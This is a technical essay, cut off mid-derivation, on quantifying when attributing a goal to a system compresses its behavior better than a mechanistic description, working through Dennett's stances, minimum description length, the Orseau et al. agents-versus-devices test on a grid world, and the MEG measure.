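# Measuring when goal attributions compress model behavior better than mechanistic descriptions

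## Two ways to describe a system, and how to measure a description's length

People can predict what a system will do from a goal it seems to pursue, or from how it works, by following its program, wiring or habits step by step. A *goal description* predicts behavior from a goal, an environment and a rule for pursuing the goal. For example, a chess program plays to win, so it will probably take an undefended queen. A *mechanistic description* predicts outputs from inputs, past outputs or internal states, without naming a goal. Most systems can be described both ways. To choose between the two descriptions, researchers have proposed comparing their total lengths, which include the description itself and the corrections needed wherever it mispredicts the observed behavior.

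The choice of description matters to people who assess AI systems, because tests cover only a small part of the situations a system will meet. A goal that accounts for what the system did in the tests also yields predictions for new situations, including ones where the system would need a new way to reach that goal. A list of observed reactions provides much less basis for prediction. Many scenarios of serious harm from AI also assume a system that competently pursues a mistaken goal, so evidence about whether a goal predicts behavior helps people judge how seriously to take those scenarios.

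### Three stances

The vocabulary comes from the philosophy of mind. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, that a human opponent might use to predict a chess computer's moves. An opponent taking the physical stance predicts from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables, and in practice people use it mostly for breakdowns (an unplugged computer will not move). An opponent taking the design stance uses knowledge of the program or the functional parts and assumes that each part does its job. An opponent taking the intentional stance also assumes that the design is a good one, and predicts the most rational move given the goals of chess and the information the computer has.

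Dennett thought that only the intentional stance was manageable for the best chess computers of 1971. He also thought the choice of stance was pragmatic. An opponent, a programmer and a repairman can each take a different stance toward the same machine without contradicting each other, and none of them has to decide whether the machine really has beliefs and desires.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turns the stances into a Bayesian test, borrows three examples of how the choice can go. A falling stone follows a parabola. Someone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it takes that path and not another, so Newtonian physics predicts its motion more easily. For a thermostat, the mechanistic description ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") and the goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting") are about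 equally simple. The last example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network can play at a high level by reacting to the board without searching ahead. Its mechanistic description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, the network's weights, but its goal can be described in a few words as "win at Go".

That last comparison is slightly too favorable to the goal, because "win at Go" does not specify a move. Predicting one also requires the rules of Go and a method for telling good moves from bad ones, and the method is the harder part to supply. This is why a goal description, as defined above, includes an environment and a rule for pursuing the goal. Orseau and colleagues leave the design stance aside, and most of it fits within the two-way split. A law of motion, a program listing and a table of reactions all count as mechanistic, since none of them names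 a goal.

### Real patterns

Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that a successful goal description reveals something about the system, even if observers pick stances for convenience. He made the case with six printed frames of black and white dots, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced every frame. It printed ten black dots, then ten white, and kept alternating to make five black bars, then added noise, from 1% in the cleanest frame to 50% in the noisiest.

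Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this full listing the bit map. The cleanest frame can be described much more briefly by stating the bars and then listing the few dots that break the pattern. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody ever finds that description. This criterion draws on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, which says that a series is random if nothing shorter than the series itself will reproduce it.

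Noise reduces the saving from describing a frame as bars plus exceptions. If each dot flips independently with a known probability, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about 73 bits at 1% noise, 422 bits at 10%, 730 bits at 25% and the full 900 at 50%. Stating the bars saves nothing in the 50% frame, even though the program started from them.

Dennett requires a description to belong to a general system that could transmit any frame. This rules out naming the six frames A to F and transmitting a single letter, because names for all possible 900-dot frames need 900 bits each. The same requirement rules out a trivial way of finding goals everywhere. Any sequence of actions maximizes some numerical score, such as one that gives 1 to that exact sequence and 0 to all others. But writing down that score means writing down the sequence, so it compresses nothing.

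Two observers can still describe the same dots differently. Dennett imagines Jones, who sees a simple pattern with a lot of noise, and Brown, who has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise. Brown's pattern is much more complicated but wrong only 5% of the time. Both bet on the next dot, allow for their error rates when choosing their odds, and get rich. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that Brown works terribly hard for each prediction, while a sloppier system lets Jones make more bets. Dennett thinks neither has to be wrong, because the better choice depends on how dangerous errors are and how much time and effort the observer can spare.

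Counting bits settles part of this disagreement. Suppose Jones's frame has 33% noise. On 900 dots, Jones then needs about 823 bits of corrections and Brown about 258, so Brown's total description is shorter if his pattern takes less than about 565 bits more to state than Jones's. The count doesn't address Jones's complaint about effort, because it measures the size of a description and not the time it takes to get a prediction from it.

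Dennett's most elaborate example shows how much a description's length can differ from the effort of predicting with it. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on or off at each tick according to one fixed rule about their neighbors. In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer from about 10 trillion of these cells and have it play chess. An observer who treats the grid as a chess player looks for a good move, while one who works from the rule has to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Dennett calls the compression stupendous, but what he describes is mostly a reduction in calculation. The rule is a few sentences long and, given the starting cells, always predicts correctly, whereas predictions from the chess description will sometimes be wrong. Most of the bits in the mechanistic description go to the starting layout, but the chess description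 also needs bits to specify which cells stand for which moves. Counting only bits may therefore give a different reason from Dennett's for preferring the goal description, and could conceivably favor the mechanistic one.

Dennett also allows that two goal descriptions can tie. Two observers, Jones and Brown, might ascribe different beliefs and desires to the same woman and predict her equally well over the years, yet disagree about particular choices, including momentous ones. Dennett holds that there need not be a deeper fact that makes one of them right.

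### Probability as code length

The bit counts above rest on a correspondence between probabilities and codes. A code assigns a string of binary digits to each possible outcome. In a prefix code no string is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each one ends. Short strings are scarce under this restriction. If outcome $x$ has a string of length $L(x)$, then the sum of $2^{-L(x)}$ over all outcomes cannot exceed 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. Probabilities cannot sum to more than 1 either, and so every probability distribution $P$ has a matching code, and every code a matching distribution, with

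$$L(x) = -\log_2 P(x).$$

Grünwald calls this the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. Rounding lengths to whole bits adds at most one bit for an entire sequence, so theorists ignore the rounding and allow fractional lengths.

An outcome with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, one with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1000 takes about 10. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in *nats*, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The lengths of successive events add because their probabilities multiply. These lengths are usually compared with the *uniform baseline*, which assigns every available action the same probability.

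A goal can compress behavior a good deal without ever identifying the exact move. Dennett remarks in a footnote that the intentional stance usually eliminates only ninety percent of the legal moves in chess. If the move played is always in the remaining tenth, the description is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits shorter per move than the uniform baseline, which adds up to 133 bits over forty moves.

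### The minimum description length principle

Anyone can improve the fit to a record by making the description more elaborate, so the description has to count too. A *two-part code* first states a hypothesis $H$ and then the data $D$ with the help of that hypothesis. Its total is

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H), \qquad L(D \mid H) = -\log_2 P(D \mid H).$$

This total is the *code length* of the data under the description. It counts the bits that state the description and the bits that correct its predictions. The *minimum description length* principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 on, is to pick the hypothesis with the smallest total. Grünwald gives the example of fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to state but misses most of the points. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points passes through every one, but it takes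 many bits to state and typically predicts new points very badly. The curve with the smallest total tends to be more complex than the line and simpler than this polynomial. Grünwald insists that the principle is a strategy for learning from limited data and does not assume that the world is simple. As the data grow, the hypothesis with the smallest total may become more complex.

Compression and prediction are closer than they appear in the two-part code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a *prequential* code, in which sender and receiver agree on a learning procedure in advance and never transmit a hypothesis. They encode each piece of data with the predictor the procedure has learned from the earlier pieces. Learning adds to the code's length through poor early predictions, and the total length measures how well the procedure predicts data it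 has not yet seen. This measure is closely related to *held-out prediction*, the prediction of behavior that nobody used to fit the description.

The weak point of the two-part code is $L(H)$. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one language and short in another, which risks making the procedure arbitrary. The most general remedy is to use a programming language. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. A one-line program can print a string of 10,000 digits that repeats 0001. For 10,000 coin tosses, almost certainly no program is much shorter than the string itself. The chance of compressing the tosses by more than 20 bits, with a code fixed beforehand, is below one in a million.

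The *reference machine* is the language or model family in which description length is measured. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any sequence by at most a constant that does not depend on the sequence. This constant hardly matters for long records, but for short ones it can exceed the difference in length between two rival descriptions, so the choice of reference machine may determine which is shorter. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every sequence, so practical work uses narrower languages in which the shortest description can be found.

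### Why the Bayesian test is the same test

A Bayesian would put the question differently and ask how probable each description is, given the behavior. Bayes' rule makes the posterior probability $P(H \mid D)$ proportional to the prior $P(H)$ times the likelihood $P(D \mid H)$. Now let the prior match the code, so that $P(H) = 2^{-L(H)}$ and a description that takes one more bit to state starts out half as probable. Then $-\log_2$ of prior times likelihood is exactly $L(H) + L(D \mid H)$. For a goal description $G$ and a mechanistic description $M$ the constant of proportionality cancels, which leaves

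$$\log_2 \frac{P(G \mid D)}{P(M \mid D)} = \big[L(M) + L(D \mid M)\big] - \big[L(G) + L(D \mid G)\big].$$

The difference in code length is the logarithm of the posterior odds. A description one bit shorter than its rival is twice as probable, and one ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as probable. The *Bayes factor*, $P(D \mid G)/P(D \mid M)$, is the part of the odds that comes from the data alone, and its logarithm is the difference in correction bits.

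In practice, we usually compare a whole family of goals with a whole family of mechanisms. A Bayesian averages the likelihood over each family, weighting every member by its prior. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) notes that the code corresponding to this average is never longer than the two-part code, because the average already includes the best single member's contribution and the other members can only add to it. If many goals in a family fit tolerably well, averaging counts all of them, while a two-part code counts only one. The two criteria therefore agree exactly when they use the same priors and combine hypotheses in the same way, and otherwise they can differ by some bits.

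The odds also compare only the candidates being considered. A goal can beat a mechanism by twenty bits even when both do worse than the uniform baseline, so every comparison should include the baseline.

### From a goal to probabilities

This applies to a goal only once the goal yields probabilities. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A mechanistic description of an agent's behavior states a policy directly, while a goal description derives one from a *utility function*, a numerical score over outcomes that represents the goal (researchers call it a reward function when it gives scores step by step). To derive the policy, one calculates the expected utility of each available action and assigns higher probabilities to actions with higher expected utility.

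The length of the goal description depends heavily on how strongly the policy favors better actions. A perfectly rational policy gives every inferior action probability zero, and since $-\log_2 0$ is infinite, a single inferior action would make the description infinitely long. Two softer policies are common. An *epsilon-greedy policy* takes a best action except for a fixed share ε of the time, and makes all mistakes equally likely. A *soft-optimal policy* makes bad mistakes rarer than mild ones, typically by making the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{expected utility}}$. At β = 0 it is the uniform baseline, and as β grows it approaches perfect rationality.

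*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a utility or reward function from observed actions. As Orseau and colleagues point out, it assumes that the system is an agent, so it cannot by itself be used to decide whether to treat the system as one.

### Twenty-five moves

Suppose a system makes 25 moves on an open 30 by 30 grid, each up, down, left or right. It goes right 12 times, then up 13 times, and stops on one of four marked cells. Under the uniform baseline, each move takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits to encode, so the full record takes 50 bits, or 34.7 nats. Another description compresses the record better than this baseline only if stating it and correcting its errors takes fewer than 50 bits in total.

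The mechanistic candidate is a table that gives the next move for each possible last move. Its four entries take 2 bits each, for a total of 8 bits, and here they amount to the rule "repeat the last move". The table's prediction gets probability 0.9, and the other three directions split the rest equally. The first move has no predecessor, so it takes 2 bits to encode. The 23 repeats take 0.15 bits each, and the one turn takes 4.9 bits.

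The candidate goal is "reach that marked cell", and picking that cell out of four takes 2 bits. The policy is epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. During the first 12 moves, right and up both shorten the path, so each has probability 0.45 and a move takes 1.15 bits to encode. After that, only up shortens the path, and a move takes 0.15 bits.

| Description | Bits to state it | Bits to correct it | Total |
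|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform baseline | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Repeat the last move | 8 | 10.4 | 18.4 |
| Reach the marked cell | 2 | 15.8 | 17.8 |

Each description beats the baseline by more than 30 bits, or odds of over a billion to one. The goal description beats the mechanistic one by only 0.6 bits, or odds of about three to two, which is too little to rely on.

Each correct prediction from the table saves 1.85 bits against the baseline, and each error adds 2.9. The table needs five correct predictions to offset its 8 bits, but a record of five moves allows only four predictions. The goal offsets its 2 bits within three moves, even though at that stage it does not determine whether the next move is right or up.

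More data would not favor this goal. Ten journeys of the same shape would take 112 bits to describe with the table and 160 with the goal, because the statement is counted only once while the corrections recur, and the goal does not predict the system's habit of going straight. The goal's early lead also depends on there being only four candidate cells. If any of the 900 cells could be the target, naming one would take 9.8 bits instead of 2, and the mechanistic description would be shorter by 7.2 bits on the original 25 moves, which corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1 in its favor. Even then, the goal's total would leave out the bits needed to describe the map of the grid and the method for finding shortest paths.

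## The Bayesian comparison of agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues built a test that takes a record of a system's behavior and returns the probability that the system is an agent. They call a system an *agent* when it is described in terms of goals and a *device* when it is described mechanistically. They tried the test on a small grid where an object moves among walls and colored balloons. Their calculation is similar to the one for the 25 moves above, but it averages over families of descriptions instead of using one of each kind.

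### Two mixtures

At each step the system receives an input and returns an output. A device is a function that takes the inputs and outputs so far and gives a probability for each possible next output. Each device $d$ gets a prior weight $w_d$, and the weights sum to 1. The device *mixture* is the weighted average of the probabilities that all the devices assign to the observed outputs:

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d \, d(y \mid x),$$

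where $y$ is the sequence of outputs and $x$ the sequence of inputs. The mixture predicts only what the system does, so it neither gains nor loses from how predictable the surroundings are.

Agents take more work to construct because each one needs a model of the environment, a utility function and an epsilon-greedy policy. The best actions have the highest value, which is the expected utility now plus the discounted expected utility later. The agent mixture, $M_g$, is a weighted average over the utility functions.

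Each mixture starts with a prior probability of one half. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

The paper's tables give the negative log likelihoods $-\ln M_d$ and $-\ln M_g$, which are code lengths in nats. A hypothesis whose code is $n$ nats shorter is favored by odds of $e^n$ to one. A different prior multiplies these odds by a fixed factor. If someone thinks only one system in a hundred is an agent, evidence of 940 to one for "agent" leaves them with odds of about nine to one.

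Orseau and colleagues call this posterior subjective and present it as a measure of how much sense it makes to call the system an agent. It is not the probability that the system contains a goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), one of whom also worked on the 2018 test, go further in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They treat the two descriptions as different kinds of explanation for the same behavior, not as competing hypotheses. On that view, a posterior of 0.99 for "agent" can still indicate that agent descriptions predict the behavior better than device descriptions, but it doesn't settle what the system is.

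### Averaging over the error rate

Since nobody knows in advance how often an agent will err, Orseau and colleagues average over every possible ε. Suppose four actions are available, and $b_k$ of them are best at step $k$ for the goal in question. The policy divides a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ equally among the best actions and ε equally among the others. (The usual epsilon-greedy policy spreads ε over all the actions, including the best ones. Keeping the two groups apart makes the average easy to calculate.) If $m$ of the $T$ moves are mistakes, the policy gives the record the probability

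$$(1-\varepsilon)^{T-m}\,\varepsilon^{m} \prod_{\text{best moves}} \frac{1}{b_k} \prod_{\text{mistakes}} \frac{1}{4-b_k}.$$

Only the powers of ε and $1-\varepsilon$ depend on the error rate. If all values of ε from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand, averaging them is a standard integral:

$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{T-m}\,\varepsilon^m \, d\varepsilon = \frac{m!\,(T-m)!}{(T+1)!} = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{m}}.$$

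The negative logarithm of the whole expression is the code length of the record under that goal:

$$\ln(T+1) + \ln\binom{T}{m} + \sum_{\text{best moves}} \ln b_k + \sum_{\text{mistakes}} \ln(4-b_k).$$

The number of mistakes can be anything from 0 to $T$, so stating it takes $\ln(T+1)$ nats. The binomial term is the number of nats needed to state which moves were mistakes. The two sums cover the choice among equally good directions and among equally bad ones. In 25 moves without a mistake, the first term is 3.3 nats and the second is zero. One mistake adds 3.2 nats for its position and up to 1.1 for its direction.

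The experiments use four goals, each with a weight of one quarter. Averaging over them makes the code at most $\ln 4$, or about 1.4 nats, longer than it would be if the best goal were known from the start.

### What the device can see

The object on the grid is a yellow triangle that can move up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way. Red, green, blue and magenta balloons sit at fixed positions. Each of the four goals is to reach a particular balloon, with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 everywhere else. Orseau and colleagues find the best actions by solving the planning problem for each balloon on the true map. Neither the map nor the planning adds to the agent's code length.

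The devices get much less information. A device's only inputs are the type of cell it is facing (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and its own last action, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 possible contexts. A deterministic device is a table with one action for each context, such as "if there is a wall in front and the last move was up, go left". There are $4^{24}$ such tables, about 280 trillion, and specifying one directly would take 33 nats.

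The device mixture gets most of this cost back by estimating the table as the record unfolds. If the system has been in a context $n$ times before and took action $i$ on $n_i$ of those occasions, the predicted probability of $i$ is

$$\frac{n_i+1}{n+4}.$$

On the first visit to a context, every action has probability 1/4. After one visit, the action taken on that visit has probability 2/5, and after ten visits with the same action, that action has probability 11/14. Contexts that never come up add nothing to the code length. For example, 25 moves around a square of four cells involve four contexts, each visited six or seven times. The formula gives about 18.1 nats for these moves, close to the 18.01 that Orseau and colleagues report for a triangle running in circles.

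### Letting the goal change

A person who turns around in the middle of a walk may have changed their mind about where to go. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) includes goals that change over time in its models of how people interpret movement. A description with a single goal has to treat one half of such a walk as a long run of mistakes.

Orseau and colleagues therefore add a *switching prior*, which averages over all possible sequences of goals. They adapted it from Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, a paper on data compression. After step $t$, the current goal continues with probability $t/(t+1)$. With probability $1/(t+1)$ the model draws a goal afresh. Writing $w_t$ for the weight of a goal before step $t$, and $\hat{w}_t$ for that weight after Bayes' rule has taken account of the move, the update is

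$$w_{t+1} = \frac{t}{t+1}\,\hat{w}_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\cdot\frac{1}{4}.$$

The second term gives every goal a little weight at each step, however badly that goal has predicted the system's behavior so far. A goal can therefore gain most of the weight quickly once the system starts to pursue it.

Because the switch rate falls over time, allowing for switches adds little to the description length of a system that never changes its goal. The probability of no switch over the whole record is $\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac34 \times \cdots$, which shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of moves, so 60 moves without a switch add at most 4.1 nats. A switch after step 20 adds $\ln 21 + \ln 4$, or 4.4 nats. Frequent switching doesn't turn everything into an agent, because every switch adds more than the $\ln 4$ nats needed to encode a move as a uniform guess. A description that invents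 a new goal for each move is therefore longer than the uniform baseline.

Summing over every way to assign one of four goals to each of 60 moves would take $4^{60}$ terms. Veness and colleagues showed how to compute the same sum by updating one weight per model at each step. They also proved that, with a switch rate of $1/t$, encoding a sequence with $s$ switches among $N$ models over $n$ steps takes at most $(s+1)(\ln N + \ln n)$ nats. For one switch among four goals in 60 moves, the bound is 11 nats.

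The switching prior did not work well with the integral over ε, probably because the integral estimates a goal's error rate from the whole record, including moves the system made while pursuing a different goal. Orseau and colleagues replaced the integral with an equally weighted mixture of 50 fixed values of ε, and expect the mixture's performance to degrade after a few hundred steps.

### The trajectories

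The table gives the paper's negative log likelihoods and the odds calculated from them. The uniform baseline, $\ln 4$ nats per move, is not in the paper and is included for the three trajectories for which the paper's text gives the number of moves.

| Trajectory | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Odds | Uniform baseline (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, 25 moves | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device | 34.7 |
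| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent | |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon, 66 moves | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent | 91.5 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device | |
| Change of goal, with switching prior | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent | |
| Change of goal, without switching prior | 64.49 | 92.14 | 1 trillion to 1 for device | |
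| Random, 100 moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device | 138.6 |

The circles are easy to describe as the behavior of a device, because each context always leads to the same move. An agent fits them poorly, since over every full circle the triangle moves away from each balloon as often as toward it, and half the moves are therefore mistakes whichever balloon is the goal. The agent's code length is 2.8 nats above the uniform baseline.

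On the straight route to the magenta balloon, the agent's lead over the device is only 6.85 nats because, as Orseau and colleagues point out, a system that mostly keeps going in one direction is also easy to describe as a device. Their evidence for an agent is much stronger on the roundabout route, even though the triangle takes 66 steps when 36 would be enough. Every move on a grid brings the triangle one step closer to the balloon or one step farther away, so if it never walked into a wall, 51 of its moves were right and 15 were wrong. Stating the number of mistakes takes 4.2 nats, stating their positions takes 33.2, and naming the goal takes up to 1.4. The other 33 or so specify choices between equally good or equally bad directions. This total is 19.5 nats below the uniform baseline, while the device description is only 8 below it. A long record can therefore give strong evidence for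 a goal even when the system pursues it rather badly.

The wall-following triangle turns whenever it meets a wall. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but they think it no longer seems like an agent once someone states the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". Their calculation doesn't compare those two descriptions. The agent mixture includes goals of reaching the four balloons but no goal of avoiding walls, so the 25-nat gap shows only that the rule predicts the triangle's behavior better than a goal of reaching a balloon does.

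Two of the posteriors in the paper do not match the likelihoods printed beside them. When one mixture is far ahead, the negative logarithm of the other's posterior should equal the gap between the two code lengths. For the circles, the gap is 19.47 nats but the table has 19.40, a difference too large to come from rounding to two decimals. For wall-following, the gap is 25.46 but the table has 17.24, so the posterior or at least one of the code lengths must be wrong. The printed posteriors imply odds for "device" of about 270 million to one for the circles and 31 million to one for wall-following. The printed likelihoods also favor "device" in both cases, and the posteriors in the other tables agree with their likelihoods.

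The trajectory with a change of goal is the only one where a modeling choice changes whether the agent or the device description wins. The triangle heads for one balloon, turns around before reaching it and goes to the green one. (Orseau and colleagues first call the abandoned target magenta and later blue. Blue fits better, since they also report that from step 3 to step 19 the triangle seems to be going anywhere but to magenta.) With one fixed goal, the agent description takes 92.14 nats and loses to the device by 27.7. The switching prior reduces this to 30.30 nats, and the agent wins by 34.2. The posterior over goals also changes sensibly, staying uncertain after the triangle turns back and clearly favoring green only once the triangle has passed the entrance of the middle corridor.

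Letting goals change is reasonable, and Orseau and colleagues report that the switching prior makes little difference on the other trajectories, so they could have used it throughout. But they didn't let the devices switch rules in the same way. A device that follows one table for the first half of the record and another for the second might also need fewer than 64.49 nats. Until someone calculates that figure, we can't tell how much of the 34-nat lead comes from giving only the goals this flexibility.

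### Random moves and the missing baseline

In the last experiment, the triangle chose each of its 100 moves at random. The device mixture needs 141.64 nats and the agent mixture 144.11, and the test returns a probability of 92% for "device". Orseau and colleagues comment that random behavior is hard to explain in either way, which is why both figures are high. They do not calculate how high is too high. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 costs $100 \ln 4$, or 138.6 nats, which is less than either mixture needs. (Their table of contexts for this run contains only 99 moves, which reproduce the device's 141.64 exactly. On 99 moves the baseline would be 137.2, and the device would look slightly worse.)

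So the device wins the comparison even though it compresses nothing. This can happen because the two posteriors must add up to 1, however poorly both mixtures predict. If the uniform baseline is added as a third candidate and each candidate gets a prior of one third, the posteriors are about 95% for the baseline, 5% for the device and less than half a percent for the agent.

The device mixture stands for a system that responds to the cell in front of it and to its own last action. A reader who sees 92% would therefore expect the random mover to show some such response, and it shows none. One could still defend the original verdict on the grounds that a random mover has no goal, so "device" is the better of the two labels.

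More data would not fix this. The device family includes the uniform policy, a table with equal probabilities in every context, and the device's estimates approach that policy as a random record grows. The agent family can imitate random movement only by tuning ε. A random mover errs three quarters of the time where one direction is best and half the time where two are. A single ε can't match both rates, and the best-fitting value that Orseau and colleagues report, around 0.6, lies between them. The agent description therefore keeps losing a little on almost every move, while the device's loss per move shrinks. With a long enough random record, the two-way test would give "device" a probability very close to 1.

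Comparing against random guessing also changes how to interpret the other results. On the roundabout route, the device description predicts better than guessing, so the agent description does better than an alternative with some predictive value. On the circles, the agent description predicts worse than guessing, so any pattern in the device's predictions would have been enough to beat it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by subtracting the uniform prediction's score from the goal's, so a goal that predicts no better than chance scores zero.

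### Goals that were not on the list

The agent mixture has only four goals to choose from, so it can fail because none of them fits, as may have happened with the walls. Allowing every conceivable goal creates the opposite problem. McGregor and colleagues proved that any deterministic behavior is the only optimal one for some combination of a goal and an environment, so optimality alone can't separate agents from devices. Their proof constructs a world where any departure from what the system actually does permanently ruins its chances of reaching the goal. They call the result a no-go theorem of sorts and cite the 2018 test as the kind of approach that has to overcome it.

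The priors can determine the result of a Bayesian test, as the circling example shows. Suppose someone adds a goal for which each of the 25 circling moves is the only best one. An agent with this goal makes no mistakes, so describing the record takes 3.3 nats plus the nats needed to pick the goal from the list. With $N$ equally weighted goals, picking one takes $\ln N$ nats, so the agent description would beat the device's 18.01 nats as long as $N$ stayed below about 2.5 million. However, a list that has a separate goal for every possible sequence of 25 moves has $4^{25}$ entries, and picking one takes 34.7 nats, exactly as many as writing down the moves.

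Long lists of goals also weaken the genuine successes. The 6.85-nat lead on the straight route would disappear if the magenta balloon were one of about 3,800 equally weighted goals instead of one of four. In their general theory, Orseau and colleagues propose a universal prior that gives simpler goals more weight, but they didn't run any experiments with it.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, had already used Bayes' theorem to attribute goals to physical objects, for a purpose in ethics. Preference utilitarianism asks people to satisfy everyone's preferences, and Oesterheld wanted a way of finding those preferences in a world that doesn't come divided into agents and surroundings. The worlds in question are cellular automata, grids like the Game of Life. For a pattern of cells $s$ and a utility function $u$,

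$$P(u \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}.$$

$P(s \mid u)$ is the probability that an approximately rational chooser trying to maximize $u$ would have picked pattern $s$. If many other patterns would serve $u$ equally well, each gets only a small share of the probability, so $P(s \mid u)$ is low when $s$ promotes something that would have happened anyway. Oesterheld's example is entropy, which increases with or without any particular object. The prior $P(u)$ favors simple utility functions, which penalizes goals tailored to a single pattern.

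Oesterheld's proposal does not compare goal attributions with a mechanistic alternative. Every pattern receives some distribution over utility functions, and Oesterheld expects meaningless patterns to end up with constant functions, which rate all outcomes the same. In a test of behavior, a constant utility function would make every action equally good and so predict them all with equal probability. This is equivalent to the uniform baseline, which Orseau and colleagues could have obtained by adding indifference as a fifth goal (with its probabilities set to sum to 1). But Oesterheld left the probabilities unspecified and did not settle how a rational chooser picks a pattern. MacDermott and colleagues contrast this with the 2018 test, in which Orseau and colleagues committed themselves to a specific model of behavior and could therefore calculate numbers.

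### Beyond the grid

The numbers come from a few short trajectories on a small grid. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves instead of writing a program to control it. The results are a good check that the formulas behave as intended, but there was no independent fact about the system, such as a planner or a reaction table in its code, that could make the verdicts right or wrong.

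Orseau and colleagues did not run the test on a learned system. They used AlphaGo's policy network to motivate their approach, but applying the test to it would require the set of best moves in every position for every candidate goal. An exact planner can compute those sets on the grid, but even very strong Go programs only estimate them, and an error in the estimate would look like a mistake by the system. Large environments raise the same difficulty, and candidate goals are harder to list without objects like the grid's colored balloons to suggest them.

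Learned systems may also hold mistaken beliefs. The general theory allows for an agent that is unsure about its environment and learns about it, but the experiments assume that the triangle knows the map. An agent that wrongly believed a corridor was open would walk to the dead end and back, and the formula would count each step toward the dead end as a mistake. Epsilon-greedy policies fit such errors poorly because their mistakes are independent of one another.

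Orseau and colleagues did not compare their test with human judgment, though they say in their conclusion that it would be informative to see how far the two agree. The closest work is by Baker and colleagues, who ran three experiments in which people watched animated figures move through simple mazes. They compared people's judgments with the predictions of Bayesian models that used soft-optimal policies and different assumptions about goals. People inferred a figure's goal while it was moving, inferred it in retrospect, and predicted what the figure would do next. The results supported an approximately rational process of inference. However, the experiments assumed that every figure was an agent, and Baker and colleagues left inferring whether something is an agent as a possible extension. Testing the 2018 posterior against human judgment would require showing people the circles, the wall-following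 and the roundabout route, and asking them whether the triangle is pursuing a goal.

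## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues built *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) around the uniform baseline. It measures how many fewer nats are needed to predict a system's choices with a goal than with that baseline. Each score applies to one system and one goal, or one family of goals, and involves no device.

MacDermott and colleagues use the running example of a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with a piece of cheese to its left or its right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. They represent this as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities attached to each variable. The variables are the position of the cheese, the mouse's move and the outcome. An analyst picks the move as the decision and the outcome as the target, then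 adds a utility function over outcomes, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

### The most random policy at each level of success

A real mouse may want the cheese and still make mistakes, unlike a perfect cheese-seeker, which would go to the cheese every time. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every expected utility that some policy can reach, and for each one they take the most random policy that reaches it. They measure randomness by *entropy*, the average number of nats needed to encode the policy's actions.

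This choice avoids adding regularities that the goal doesn't explain. A mouse could get the cheese 80% of the time by always succeeding when the cheese is on the left and succeeding 60% of the time when it is on the right. Wanting cheese doesn't explain the difference between the two sides, so the maximum entropy policy has an 80% success rate on both.

The score uses whichever of these policies best predicts the real one, $\pi$:

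$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D} \Big(\ln \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{pa}_D) - \ln \frac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi'$ ranges over the maximum entropy policies for the utility function $U$, the sum runs over the decisions, $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is the information available at decision $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of possible actions.

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. For a single decision, the maximum entropy policies are the soft-optimal ones. Going toward the cheese has utility 1 and going away has utility −1, so

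$$P(\text{toward}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}.$$

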